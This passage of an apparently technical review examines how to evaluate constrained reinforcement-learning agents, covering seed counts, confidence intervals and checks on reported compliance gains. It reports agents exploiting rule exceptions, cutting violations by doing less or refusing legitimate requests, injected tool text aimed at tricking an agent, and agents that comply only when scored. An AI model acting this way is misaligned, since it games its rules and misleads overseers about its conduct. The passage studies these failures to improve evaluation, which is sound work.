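| HalfCheetah, two agents, 5 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,141 | 0.0 | 1,138 | 0.10 |
| | MACPO | 1,374 | 22.0 | 1,317 | 5.00 |

On HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned almost the same reward under limits of 25 and 5 speeding steps, but it fell too far short of the best compliant policy for this to be reliable evidence of how the limit affects the attainable reward. It used none of the 25 speeding steps it was allowed, and CA-MAMBA earned more than twice as much under the same limit with a tenth of the training.

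MACPO's average costs on HalfCheetah were 22.0 and 5.0, much closer to the two limits, so its 4% drop in reward is a more relevant comparison. However, the loose-limit result comes from only two runs, and the reward difference of 57 is smaller than the standard deviation within either group.

The four-agent Ant results show that a loss can be larger than chance would normally produce even when the rule does not require it. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 143 less reward under the limit of 1 than under the limit of 25. With three runs per limit, the 95% interval for this loss is about 40 to 240, though chance remains possible because this is one of six comparisons in the table. The team trained under the loose limit averaged only 0.1 speeding steps, so on average it also met the tight limit. A reward of about 1,866 was therefore attainable under the tight limit, but the team trained under that limit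 did not learn a policy that achieved it.

This check requires no new training. For each policy trained under a loose limit, a reader can check whether its average cost also satisfies the stricter limit. If it does, and its return is higher than that of the policy trained under the stricter limit, then imperfect learning lowered the second policy's return by at least the difference.

### Seeds and intervals

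Two training runs with identical settings can end with very different policies, so the relevant sample size is the number of runs. Testing each policy on more episodes measures that policy more precisely but does not show how another run would have turned out.

If n runs have an average return m and a standard deviation s, the usual 95% interval for the expected return is

m ± t × s / √n,

where t depends on the number of runs and is 4.30 for three of them. The half-width is then 4.30 / √3 = 2.48 standard deviations. When CA-MAMBA ignored cost on HalfCheetah, one set of three runs averaged 2,683 with a standard deviation of 1,402. The interval is 2,683 ± 3,483, or from about −800 to 6,170. It is wide enough to include both a robot that goes nowhere and one that earns more than twice the measured average.

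The average loss of 3% under HalfCheetah's speed limit of 25 is just as uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of about 50% to a loss of nearly 60%. These calculations assume that returns are roughly normally distributed, and there are too few runs to check this.

The next table shows what different numbers of runs can detect. Its second column assumes that the standard deviation of each team's returns across runs is 10% of the baseline's average.

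| Runs per team | 95% interval around the measured difference | Smallest p-value from a paired sign-flip test | Chance of missing a failure that affects one run in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 23% | 0.25 | 51% |
| 5 | ± 15% | 0.06 | 33% |
| 10 | ± 9% | 0.002 | 11% |
| 20 | ± 6% | 0.000002 | 1% |

The sign-flip test uses the differences between paired runs from the two teams. With n pairs, the signs of these differences can be reversed in 2ⁿ ways, and the p-value is the share of these that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if one team does better in every pair. Yin and colleagues call their five-seed tests coarse and use ten seeds for their main comparisons. VERA had fewer violations in all ten pairs, which gave the smallest possible p-value, about 0.002.

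The last column matters because training sometimes fails outright. In another of Yin and colleagues' tasks, which involves physical force and contact, a version with neither of VERA's components first learned the task and then collapsed in two of ten runs. At that rate, a set of three runs would have about an even chance of including no collapse. If one of the constrained team's runs collapsed and none of the baseline's did, the average loss would be large but a poor guide to a typical run.

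Pairing runs by seed can narrow an interval if both runs in a pair are affected by the same chance factors, such as difficult test scenarios, but it did not do so for VERA. The reported effect size implies that the ten differences in success had a standard deviation of about 10.1 points, while unrelated runs would give about 8.2. With the 10.1-point standard deviation, the formula above gives an interval of 1.5 to 16.0 points for VERA's lead, slightly wider than the published interval of 3.20 to 14.97. Yin and colleagues obtained theirs by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed differences and tends to give intervals that are too narrow for samples this small. Both intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion stands, but the size of the lead remains uncertain.

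A seed may not control a run's randomness. In Shmueli and Shperberg's code, the seed number only labels the run and is never passed to the random number generators. Their runs are still independent samples, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. But nobody can reproduce a particular run from its seed, and pairing CA-MAMBA's runs by seed number would be pointless.

A single run can be badly misleading. In Li and Shi's (2026) experiments on theorem proving with language models, reported in *RLVP*, an extra reward for partial progress seemed to speed up learning by a factor of 2.4 in a pilot run, but the effect reversed when they repeated the same configuration. With five seeds per method, the speedup was a factor of about 1.6 for their smaller model.

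Their results also show why readers should look for missing runs. For a model with 30 billion parameters, three of five runs without the extra reward became unstable, and a safeguard stopped them. The reported final success of 100% is an average over the remaining two. Counting the stopped runs as failures would give 40%. A study that left out a constrained team's failed runs in the same way could hide most of the performance lost in training.

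To support a claim that a rule causes no meaningful loss, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then show that the whole interval for the loss lies below that threshold. An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that the rule is harmless. Similarly, Yin and colleagues state that they do not treat a p-value above 0.05 as evidence that two methods perform equally well. If the threshold is 5% of return and runs vary as much as those in the table, showing no meaningful loss takes about 32 runs per team, even when the measured difference is exactly zero.

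### A task on which a loss could show

When a baseline rarely succeeds, a rule can't reduce its performance much. Li and Shi's main test on a realistic benchmark has this floor effect. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on TerminalBench, where a single agent completes tasks by entering commands on a computer. One version learned only from whether it completed the task, while the other also received a penalty for destructive actions, such as deleting a whole directory or database.

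Over five seeds, the version with the penalty completed 9.7% of tasks and the version without it 12.2%. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode with the penalty. Li and Shi call the two success rates statistically equal because they lie within one standard deviation of each other.

The data do not establish that the two versions perform equally. The measured loss is 2.5 points, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 12.6 points to a gain of 7.6. The largest loss in that range exceeds the baseline's entire success rate. If the penalty had halved success, the expected drop would have been 6 points, too small for this experiment to detect reliably. Narrowing the interval to ± 3 points would take about 40 seeds per version. Using a stronger model or easier tasks would be more efficient, because halving an 80% success rate would produce a 40-point drop.

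The floor creates another problem that more seeds would not solve. The few tasks a weak model completes are probably the easiest, and these may not require any action near the boundary of the rule. Harder tasks might involve legitimate deletions that a cautious agent would avoid. Li and Shi acknowledge that their strongest result on a real benchmark comes from a setting with very low success, and that a more capable model still needs testing.

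In the software repair experiment, the success rate was zero with and without rewards and penalties for the agent's working habits. Agents that received these signals behaved differently, running more tests and making more edits, but the experiment cannot show whether the signals reduce success, because the success rate without them was already as low as possible.

Li and Shi's synthetic tasks are more informative on this point. They cover system administration and customer service, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on the outcome completed the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. The full training method kept success high and reduced violations almost to zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Incomplete versions of the method did not reliably do both, so a loss of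 performance could have shown up on these tasks.

However, Li and Shi chose rules that do not determine whether the agent can complete the task, so the unavoidable loss should be about zero. Their result shows that training can avoid adding further loss, but it is weaker evidence about rules that forbid useful shortcuts.

The full method also gave the agents scripted examples of compliant behaviour and credit for taking the required steps. The baseline apparently had neither. Such help can affect success as well as compliance. In a different task, where agents never discovered a necessary step, a single example raised success from zero to 100%. A fairer baseline would receive the same examples without the penalty.

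A different problem makes Yin and colleagues' network unsuitable for measuring a trade-off. A job fails if its satellite or drone goes out of reach, so violating the coverage rule doesn't help the team complete more jobs. Avoiding violations should help, and the results are consistent with this. MAPPO completed 26.4% of jobs, the tuned constrained version completed 40.2%, and the version that could choose only feasible actions completed 56.7%. We can therefore learn little from these figures about rules that conflict with the task.

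Another of their tests, a resource-allocation task, does contain such a conflict, because agents gained by requesting more than their share of a limited capacity. With the candidate comparison, teams succeeded 63.5% of the time but exceeded the capacity in every decision. Without it, they succeeded about 49.5% of the time and exceeded the capacity in 1.4% to 5.7% of decisions. Since the higher success rate came with constant violations, a study that enforced the capacity limit in this task could find a real loss. The 14-point gap does not measure that loss, because the teams faced the same rule but learned differently.

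A win rate near 100% can be conclusive even though one near zero is not. After 5 million steps on the 8m map, MAPPO-Lagrangian won practically every battle while losing an average of 0.9 of its eight units. Win rate cannot exceed 100%, so a limit of 0.9 casualties need barely reduce it on that map. Whether a limit of zero would reduce it further is unknown, because the team did not meet that limit.

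## Checking whether a reported compliance gain is real

A team can raise its compliance rate (the share of episodes without a violation) by doing the task more carefully, as the designer wants, or by failing at the task without breaking any rule. The rate can also look good because the rule never constrained the team, because a shield removed the violations before anyone counted them, or because the team found a loophole. An average number of violations can also hide a few very bad episodes. Researchers can find signs of most of these problems in data they already have.

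### Success and compliance in the same episode

The transport test in *SafeDiSTL* shows how much it can matter whether a team succeeds and complies in the same episode. Three agents, each with a mass of 1, push a shared package with a mass of 50 past obstacles to a goal. The rule requires the package to stay at least 2 centimetres from every obstacle for the whole episode. The obstacles block the direct route but leave room for a detour. Each method was run with six seeds, with 15 million training steps and 500 test episodes per seed.

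The table gives the results with one obstacle. The last two columns are calculations from the averages.

| Method | Return | Reached goal | Kept rule | Did both | Successes that complied | Failures that complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 133.7 | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 12% | 7% |
| MACPO | 49.3 | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | – | 9% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 105.5 | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 21% | 40% |
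| SafeDiSTL | 125.8 | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 84% | 80% |
| Equal division, peak cost | 58.9 | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% | too few | 75% |
| Equal division, cost at every step | 46.8 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 0.0% | – | 58% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian tripled the compliance rate, from 10.4% to 33.4%. But its safe success, the share of episodes that reached the goal and kept the rule, was 7.0%, against 8.8% for the team without the rule. The standard deviations across seeds were 3.7 and 4.4 points, so the two teams may well be equally good at delivering the package safely.

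The MAPPO-Lagrangian team's extra compliance came from failed episodes. Episodes that failed but complied rose from 1.6% to 26.4% of the total, an increase of 24.8 points, which is more than the 23.0-point gain in the overall compliance rate. Among the episodes in which the team reached the goal, 7.0 / 33.9, or about 21%, complied. Among its failures, (33.4 − 7.0) / (100 − 33.9), or about 40%, complied.

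The constraint raised the share of successes that complied from 12% to 21%. But the team also reached the goal less than half as often, so it succeeded while complying about as often as before.

SafeDiSTL kept the rule in 82.0% of episodes and had a safe success rate of 35.6%, about four times that of the unconstrained team. This gain is real but smaller than the rise in compliance, because 44.8 of the 71.6 percentage points added to compliance came from episodes in which the package never reached the goal.

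Return also overstates how well the constrained team performed. SafeDiSTL's return was only 6% below the unconstrained team's, but it reached the goal in 42.2% of episodes, compared with 75.7% for the unconstrained team. The reward gives credit for moving the package closer, so a team can earn most of it without finishing. *SafeDiSTL*'s claim to retain the performance of unconstrained policies therefore holds much better for return than for deliveries.

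A reader who has only the success rate G and the compliance rate K can't recover the safe success rate. It can lie anywhere between

max(0, G + K − 100%) and min(G, K).

For MAPPO-Lagrangian, this range is 0% to 33.4%, so the separate rates are consistent with both a team that never succeeds safely and one that does so in a third of its episodes. For SafeDiSTL, the range is 24.2% to 42.2%. Even the low end is well above the unconstrained team's 8.8%, so here the separate rates would have been enough to show an improvement.

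The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian followed the rule in 21.2% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for SafeDiSTL, but had a lower safe success rate, 2.2% compared with 3.5%. Both differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. A version with equal division and an adaptive multiplier had the highest compliance rate, 70.8%, but succeeded safely in only 0.6% of episodes.

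When a task has no clear point of success, a study can count an episode's return as zero if the team broke the rule, then average the returns across episodes. *SafeDiSTL* calls this average safe return and reports it for the navigation test. MAPPO-Lagrangian had a higher safe return than the equal-division team (69.8 versus 36.4), even though it stayed connected in fewer episodes (56.6% versus 90.4%).

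### Teams that do less

The equal-division teams in the transport table are extreme cases of a common problem. Many violations require activity, so a penalty that makes agents less active reduces violations without making the agents any better at avoiding them. A robot that stays still rarely hits anything, and one that hasn't learned to run can't exceed a speed limit.

A compliance gain may not be real if output falls along with violations. Suppose a warehouse team makes 10 deliveries with 4 collisions, and after training with a penalty makes 5 deliveries with 2 collisions. The penalty has halved the collisions, but the team still has 0.4 collisions per delivery. Dividing violations by deliveries, distance travelled or another measure of work reveals this. Testing a team that does nothing also helps, because it shows what compliance rate is possible without any skill.

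Violations can fall by more than a drop in output would explain. In *SafeDiSTL*'s traffic test, MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 42.5% as many trips as the unconstrained team but spent 0.9% as much time above the cap, so its time above the cap per trip was about 98% lower. This correction is rough because violations need not rise in proportion to trips, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute to lower output alone.

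Reporting task success alongside cost also shows whether agents lowered the cost by not acting. For example, when Shmueli and Shperberg weighted cost too heavily in StarCraft, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, checked for inaction by splitting the tasks. Yu studied a single language-model agent that used software tools for banking, travel and office work, while text planted in the tools' output was meant to trick it into harmful actions. A gate program compared each action with a written policy, and Yu trained the agent to prefer its own compliant runs to runs that contained a forbidden action. After training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3% in tests with the gate switched off, averaged over three training seeds.

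An agent could achieve a compliance gain by looking things up and never changing anything. Yu therefore scored the tasks that require a change, such as sending money, separately. Success on these tasks barely changed, from 21.5% before training to 21.1% after, which suggests that the agent still made changes when tasks required them.

However, the combined figure hid a large drop for travel tasks. In the one seed for which Yu gives separate results, success on tasks that require a change fell from 64.3% to zero for travel, rose from 12.9% to 23.7% for office tasks, and stayed at 25.0% for banking. The violation rate for travel may therefore be lower in large part because the agent no longer completes tasks that require it to act. A check for inaction needs separate results for each type of task, because gains in one can offset a large drop in another.

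The gate may have contributed to the collapse. Some of the successful runs that Yu collected for training contained an action the gate would block. In 26 of 71 such cases, the user had asked for that action. If an agent learns from such a gate to turn down legitimate requests, its measured compliance improves while it becomes less useful. A reader should find out how often the checker flags acceptable behaviour before trusting a compliance rate.

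Yu also measured, independently of the gate, how often the planted text succeeded in its aim. This rate fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, so the training did remove real harm. However, this measure misses the many violations that do no damage in a given test. An agent trained on examples of successful attacks reached a similar 0.4% but still broke the policy in 22.0% of runs.

### Averages that hide bad episodes

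Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, measured how evenly violations by trained agents were spread across episodes, which an average does not show. They used Craftax, a survival game in which a single agent gathers resources and fights creatures. Their main rule banned killing harmless animals, which are an easy source of food.

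They compared a penalty for each violation (in some versions, violations also ended the episode), a range of fixed weights on violations, a learned multiplier, and a score that judges each episode as a whole. Each method had three seeds per setting. The per-episode score is

score = g(v) × return − ρv,

where v is the number of violations in the episode and ρ is a small charge for each. The factor g(v) is close to 1 while v is within a tolerated number and close to 0 beyond it. With one tolerated kill and ρ = 1, an episode with a return of 30 and one kill scores about 29. A second kill lowers the score to about −2, and good conduct in other episodes can't make up for it.

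To train on this score, the algorithm rewards the agent at each step with the change in the score since the previous step. The agent also observes its running totals of reward and violations, since the best action depends on whether it has used up its allowance of violations.

Without the rule, the agent had a return of 37.1 and killed at least one harmless animal in 95% of episodes. Under strict compliance, the return fell to about 31 with every method, a loss of about 16%. Singh and colleagues attribute this loss to the environment because the methods had similar returns. That is reasonable evidence, but the methods shared the same network, learning algorithm and settings, so they may all have fallen short of the best return possible under the rule. Singh and colleagues note that growing plants for food, which the rule permits, makes a high return possible without killing, so an agent that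 had learned to farm well might have lost less than 16%.

The next table compares agents that kill occasionally and have similar returns. Each row covers about 2,400 test episodes.

| Training method | Return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode score, one kill tolerated | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned multiplier, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
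| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. The two agents had almost the same return, and both averaged roughly half a kill per episode, but the agent with the learned multiplier exceeded one kill about three times as often. The difference is statistically clear but small, about one episode in 100.

The agent with the fixed weight killed in 76% of episodes and averaged about 0.9 kills, so the difference was visible even in an ordinary average. Its return was also higher, and in this game a higher return generally comes with more killing, so the mismatch probably makes its worst episodes look worse than those of an agent with a return of 34. Singh and colleagues instead consider the comparison generous to this agent because of its higher return.

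Singh and colleagues also tested whether the extra observations explained the result. They gave the running totals to agents trained with a fixed weight, and these agents' worst episodes stayed close to those of ordinary fixed-weight agents with a similar return. The scoring method therefore seems to explain the difference.

A second rule allowed eight units of wood per episode and counted each further unit as a violation. At a return of about 34.5, the agent with the per-episode score had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the learned multiplier. The averages for the worst tenth of episodes were 1.14 and 3.73.

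Averaging over seeds can also hide bad episodes, as the figure of 1.14 shows. If 10% of all episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average about two or more. The two published figures are compatible only if 1.14 is an average of separate results for each seed and most of the bad episodes came from one seed. A designer who deploys a single trained policy needs to know whether it might be the one from that seed, so a study should report the worst episodes for each seed.

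The way a study counts violations can also shorten the tail of the recorded counts. If the environment ends an episode at the first violation, the count for that episode can never exceed one. Craftax's built-in achievement flags similarly register only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode. Singh and colleagues therefore tested every agent in the same environment, with no penalties or early endings, and counted every kill.

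These precautions matter less for some rules, such as a cap on average power use. A low reading in one hour can offset a high reading in another, and Singh and colleagues accept that the average is the right measure in this case.

### Rules that never bind

A high compliance rate isn't a result of training if the team would have kept the rule anyway. This was the case for the third rule in Craftax, which banned killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away, on the grounds that such a killing isn't self-defence. Singh and colleagues found that the agent without the rule did this in 0.0014% of steps. Their test data imply an average episode of about 330 steps, so a violation occurred about once in 200 episodes. Any training method that left this behaviour unchanged could show a compliance rate above 99%.

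The simplest way to check whether a rule binds is to measure how often the unconstrained baseline violates it. In the transport test, the baseline followed the rule in only 10.4% of episodes, so the rule was clearly binding. A learned multiplier can also show whether a rule binds. Under the ban on killing harmless animals, the multiplier stayed near zero whenever the limit was looser than the unconstrained agent's violation rate.

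A rule that doesn't bind can still interfere with training. Singh and colleagues tested a version of the per-episode score that a network had learned from pairs of episodes labeled by which was better. For the rule about distant creatures, no training episode had more than one violation, so the network had no information about episodes with more. At a return of 40, it scored an episode with three violations at −21.9 and an episode with one at −26.2, so the worse episode got the higher score.

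Agents trained with this learned score had an average return of 35.2, compared with 36.7 for agents trained with the researchers' hand-written score, and they were no safer. The difference of 1.5 could be due to chance, since the reported uncertainty on the lower figure is ±4.5, but the wrong ranking is a defect regardless of its effect on return.

When a baseline hardly ever breaks a rule, researchers can test compliance in conditions that make violations more likely. For the rule about distant creatures, the test could award points for long-range kills. For a collision ban in a warehouse, it could add robots until an unconstrained team collides regularly.

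### Violations that a shield removes

If a shield works, the number of executed violations is zero even when the policy acts at random. A count of zero therefore describes the policy and shield together, and is not evidence of what the policy has learned.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds shields for teams whose members see only part of the scene. With the better of its two shields, teams reached many of their targets without colliding. The comparison with unshielded policies makes this result informative because it shows that the policies would otherwise have collided.

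To find out what a policy has learned, a researcher can turn the shield off in simulation and count violations, or leave it on and count how often it intervenes. Yu did both. Before training, 37.2% of runs contained a violation with the shield off, and the shield intervened in 39.2% of runs when it was on. After training, in the seed for which Yu reports both figures, they were 9.2% and 8.8%. Counting only executed violations with the shield on would have hidden this improvement, because the agent would have had no violations by the shield's own standard either before or after training.

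The two measures can differ because the shield changes which situations the policy encounters. After the shield blocks an action, an agent may try another forbidden action or take a different route. Switching the shield off better estimates what would happen without it, while the frequency of intervention better estimates how much the deployed system depends on it.

If a reliable shield will always stay in place, executed violations are the right measure of safety. The policy's own behaviour matters when the shield might fail or someone plans to remove it. For example, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding a policy early in training and lifting the shield gradually as the policy becomes safe. That plan requires evidence of how safely the policy acts without the shield.

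*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) is a good model for reporting. One of its tables lists each agent's safety without a shield, its safety with each shield, and the share of actions that the shield allowed. On one drone task, the unshielded figures, which are apparently probabilities of a violation, were 0.014 for a timid agent, 0.240 for a greedy one and 0.962 for a random one. A shield that only has to keep this probability below 0.2 therefore achieves nothing for the timid agent, which is already below that limit. The share of allowed actions matters because a shield could also achieve safety by blocking nearly everything.

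### Keeping the wording of a rule

An agent can have no recorded violations and still do what a rule was meant to prevent. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) studies one way this happens, which he calls norm avoidance. It can occur when a rule has exceptions and the agent can cause one to apply.

In Alcaraz's example, a simulated taxi carries a passenger to a building on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi must not speed unless it is late, and the rules treat it as late if it has a passenger in the evening. In one version of the task, the taxi received no penalty for time spent before it picked up its passenger. It learned to wait for the evening, when it could drive fast. It earned the maximum reward of 140.5 and had no recorded violations.

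The reward rules imply that the taxi drove nine steps with its passenger, losing 4.5 points at high speed instead of the 9 it would have lost at the legal speed. Waiting carried no penalty, so this small gain of 4.5 points was enough to make the loophole worthwhile.

Other exceptions create the same incentive. Alcaraz describes a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram could wait at a stop to collect more passengers and then speed to make up the time. He also cites a version of Pac-Man in which the agent may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent benefits from seeking out orange ghosts.

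The usual violation count misses this behaviour because it leaves out excused breaches. Alcaraz addresses this by recording separately whether an action is contrary to the rule and whether an exception applies. A violation is an action contrary to the rule to which no exception applies. For the taxi, the record would show several speeding steps, all excused.

Excused breaches can be legitimate, so the next step is to find out who caused the exception. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. A self-driving car that uses the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road is not responsible for the exception, but the taxi is, because it could have set off earlier. Alcaraz also allows an agent to use an exception it caused while doing another legitimate task, provided the task left it no alternative.

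Alcaraz's simplest method for preventing norm avoidance has the agent first minimise violations, then minimise breaches covered by exceptions that it caused, and only then maximise reward. This method produced the desired behaviour in four of six small test cases. Of two extended versions, one did so in five cases and the other in all six, but both also need the designer to label the states in which the agent achieves a goal. A policy that only maximised reward behaved as desired in one case.

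These results show that the idea can work, but the test was mild. Alcaraz designed the cases around his own definition, and each had only a few states and no randomness. The reward-maximising policy was also a weak baseline because it openly broke the rule in three of the cases. An agent like the taxi, which minimises recorded violations and otherwise maximises reward, would have been a better one.

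Alcaraz points out that agents on a team might also cooperate to trigger exceptions for one another, which his methods don't cover. Suppose robots may leave their marked lane only if something blocks it. Robot A stops in the lane, and robot B then takes a shortcut outside it. B did not cause the exception, and A never left the lane, so checking each robot separately would find nothing wrong. To detect this, a study would have to check whether any member of the team caused the exception that another member used.

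A rule without exceptions can also fail to serve its purpose if it covers only part of the problem. In the traffic test in *SafeDiSTL*, the cap applied only to the central region. Under SafeDiSTL, the time vehicles spent in the centre fell by 91%, but their total time in the whole network rose by 3% because they were waiting in the outer regions. Fewer vehicles finished their trips, so total time per completed trip rose by 44%. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to keep the centre clear, but not if it is to reduce delays. An evaluation could detect this problem by measuring the harm that the rule is meant to prevent, both where the rule applies and where it doesn't.

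Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that testing an agent while it is being scored cannot establish how it behaves when it isn't, because an agent that always complies and one that complies only when it expects to be scored can produce the same test results. Better counting can't remove this limit.

### What a report should contain

The table lists the figures that would let a reader check a claimed compliance gain. Each should cover both the unconstrained baseline and the constrained team, with separate results for each seed.

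| What to report | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|
| Share of episodes with success and compliance, success only, compliance only, and neither | Compliance that comes mainly from failed episodes |
| Amount of work done, and violations per unit of work, for each type of task | Agents that do less |
| Share of episodes above the tolerated number of violations, and the average for the worst tenth | A few very bad episodes behind a good average |
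| The baseline's violation rate and the final multiplier | A rule that never binds |
| Violations with the shield off, how often it intervenes, and the share of actions it allows | A policy that depends on its shield |
| Excused breaches, and which agent caused each exception | Loopholes |
| How the study counts violations, and whether a violation ends the episode | Counts that leave out repeated violations |
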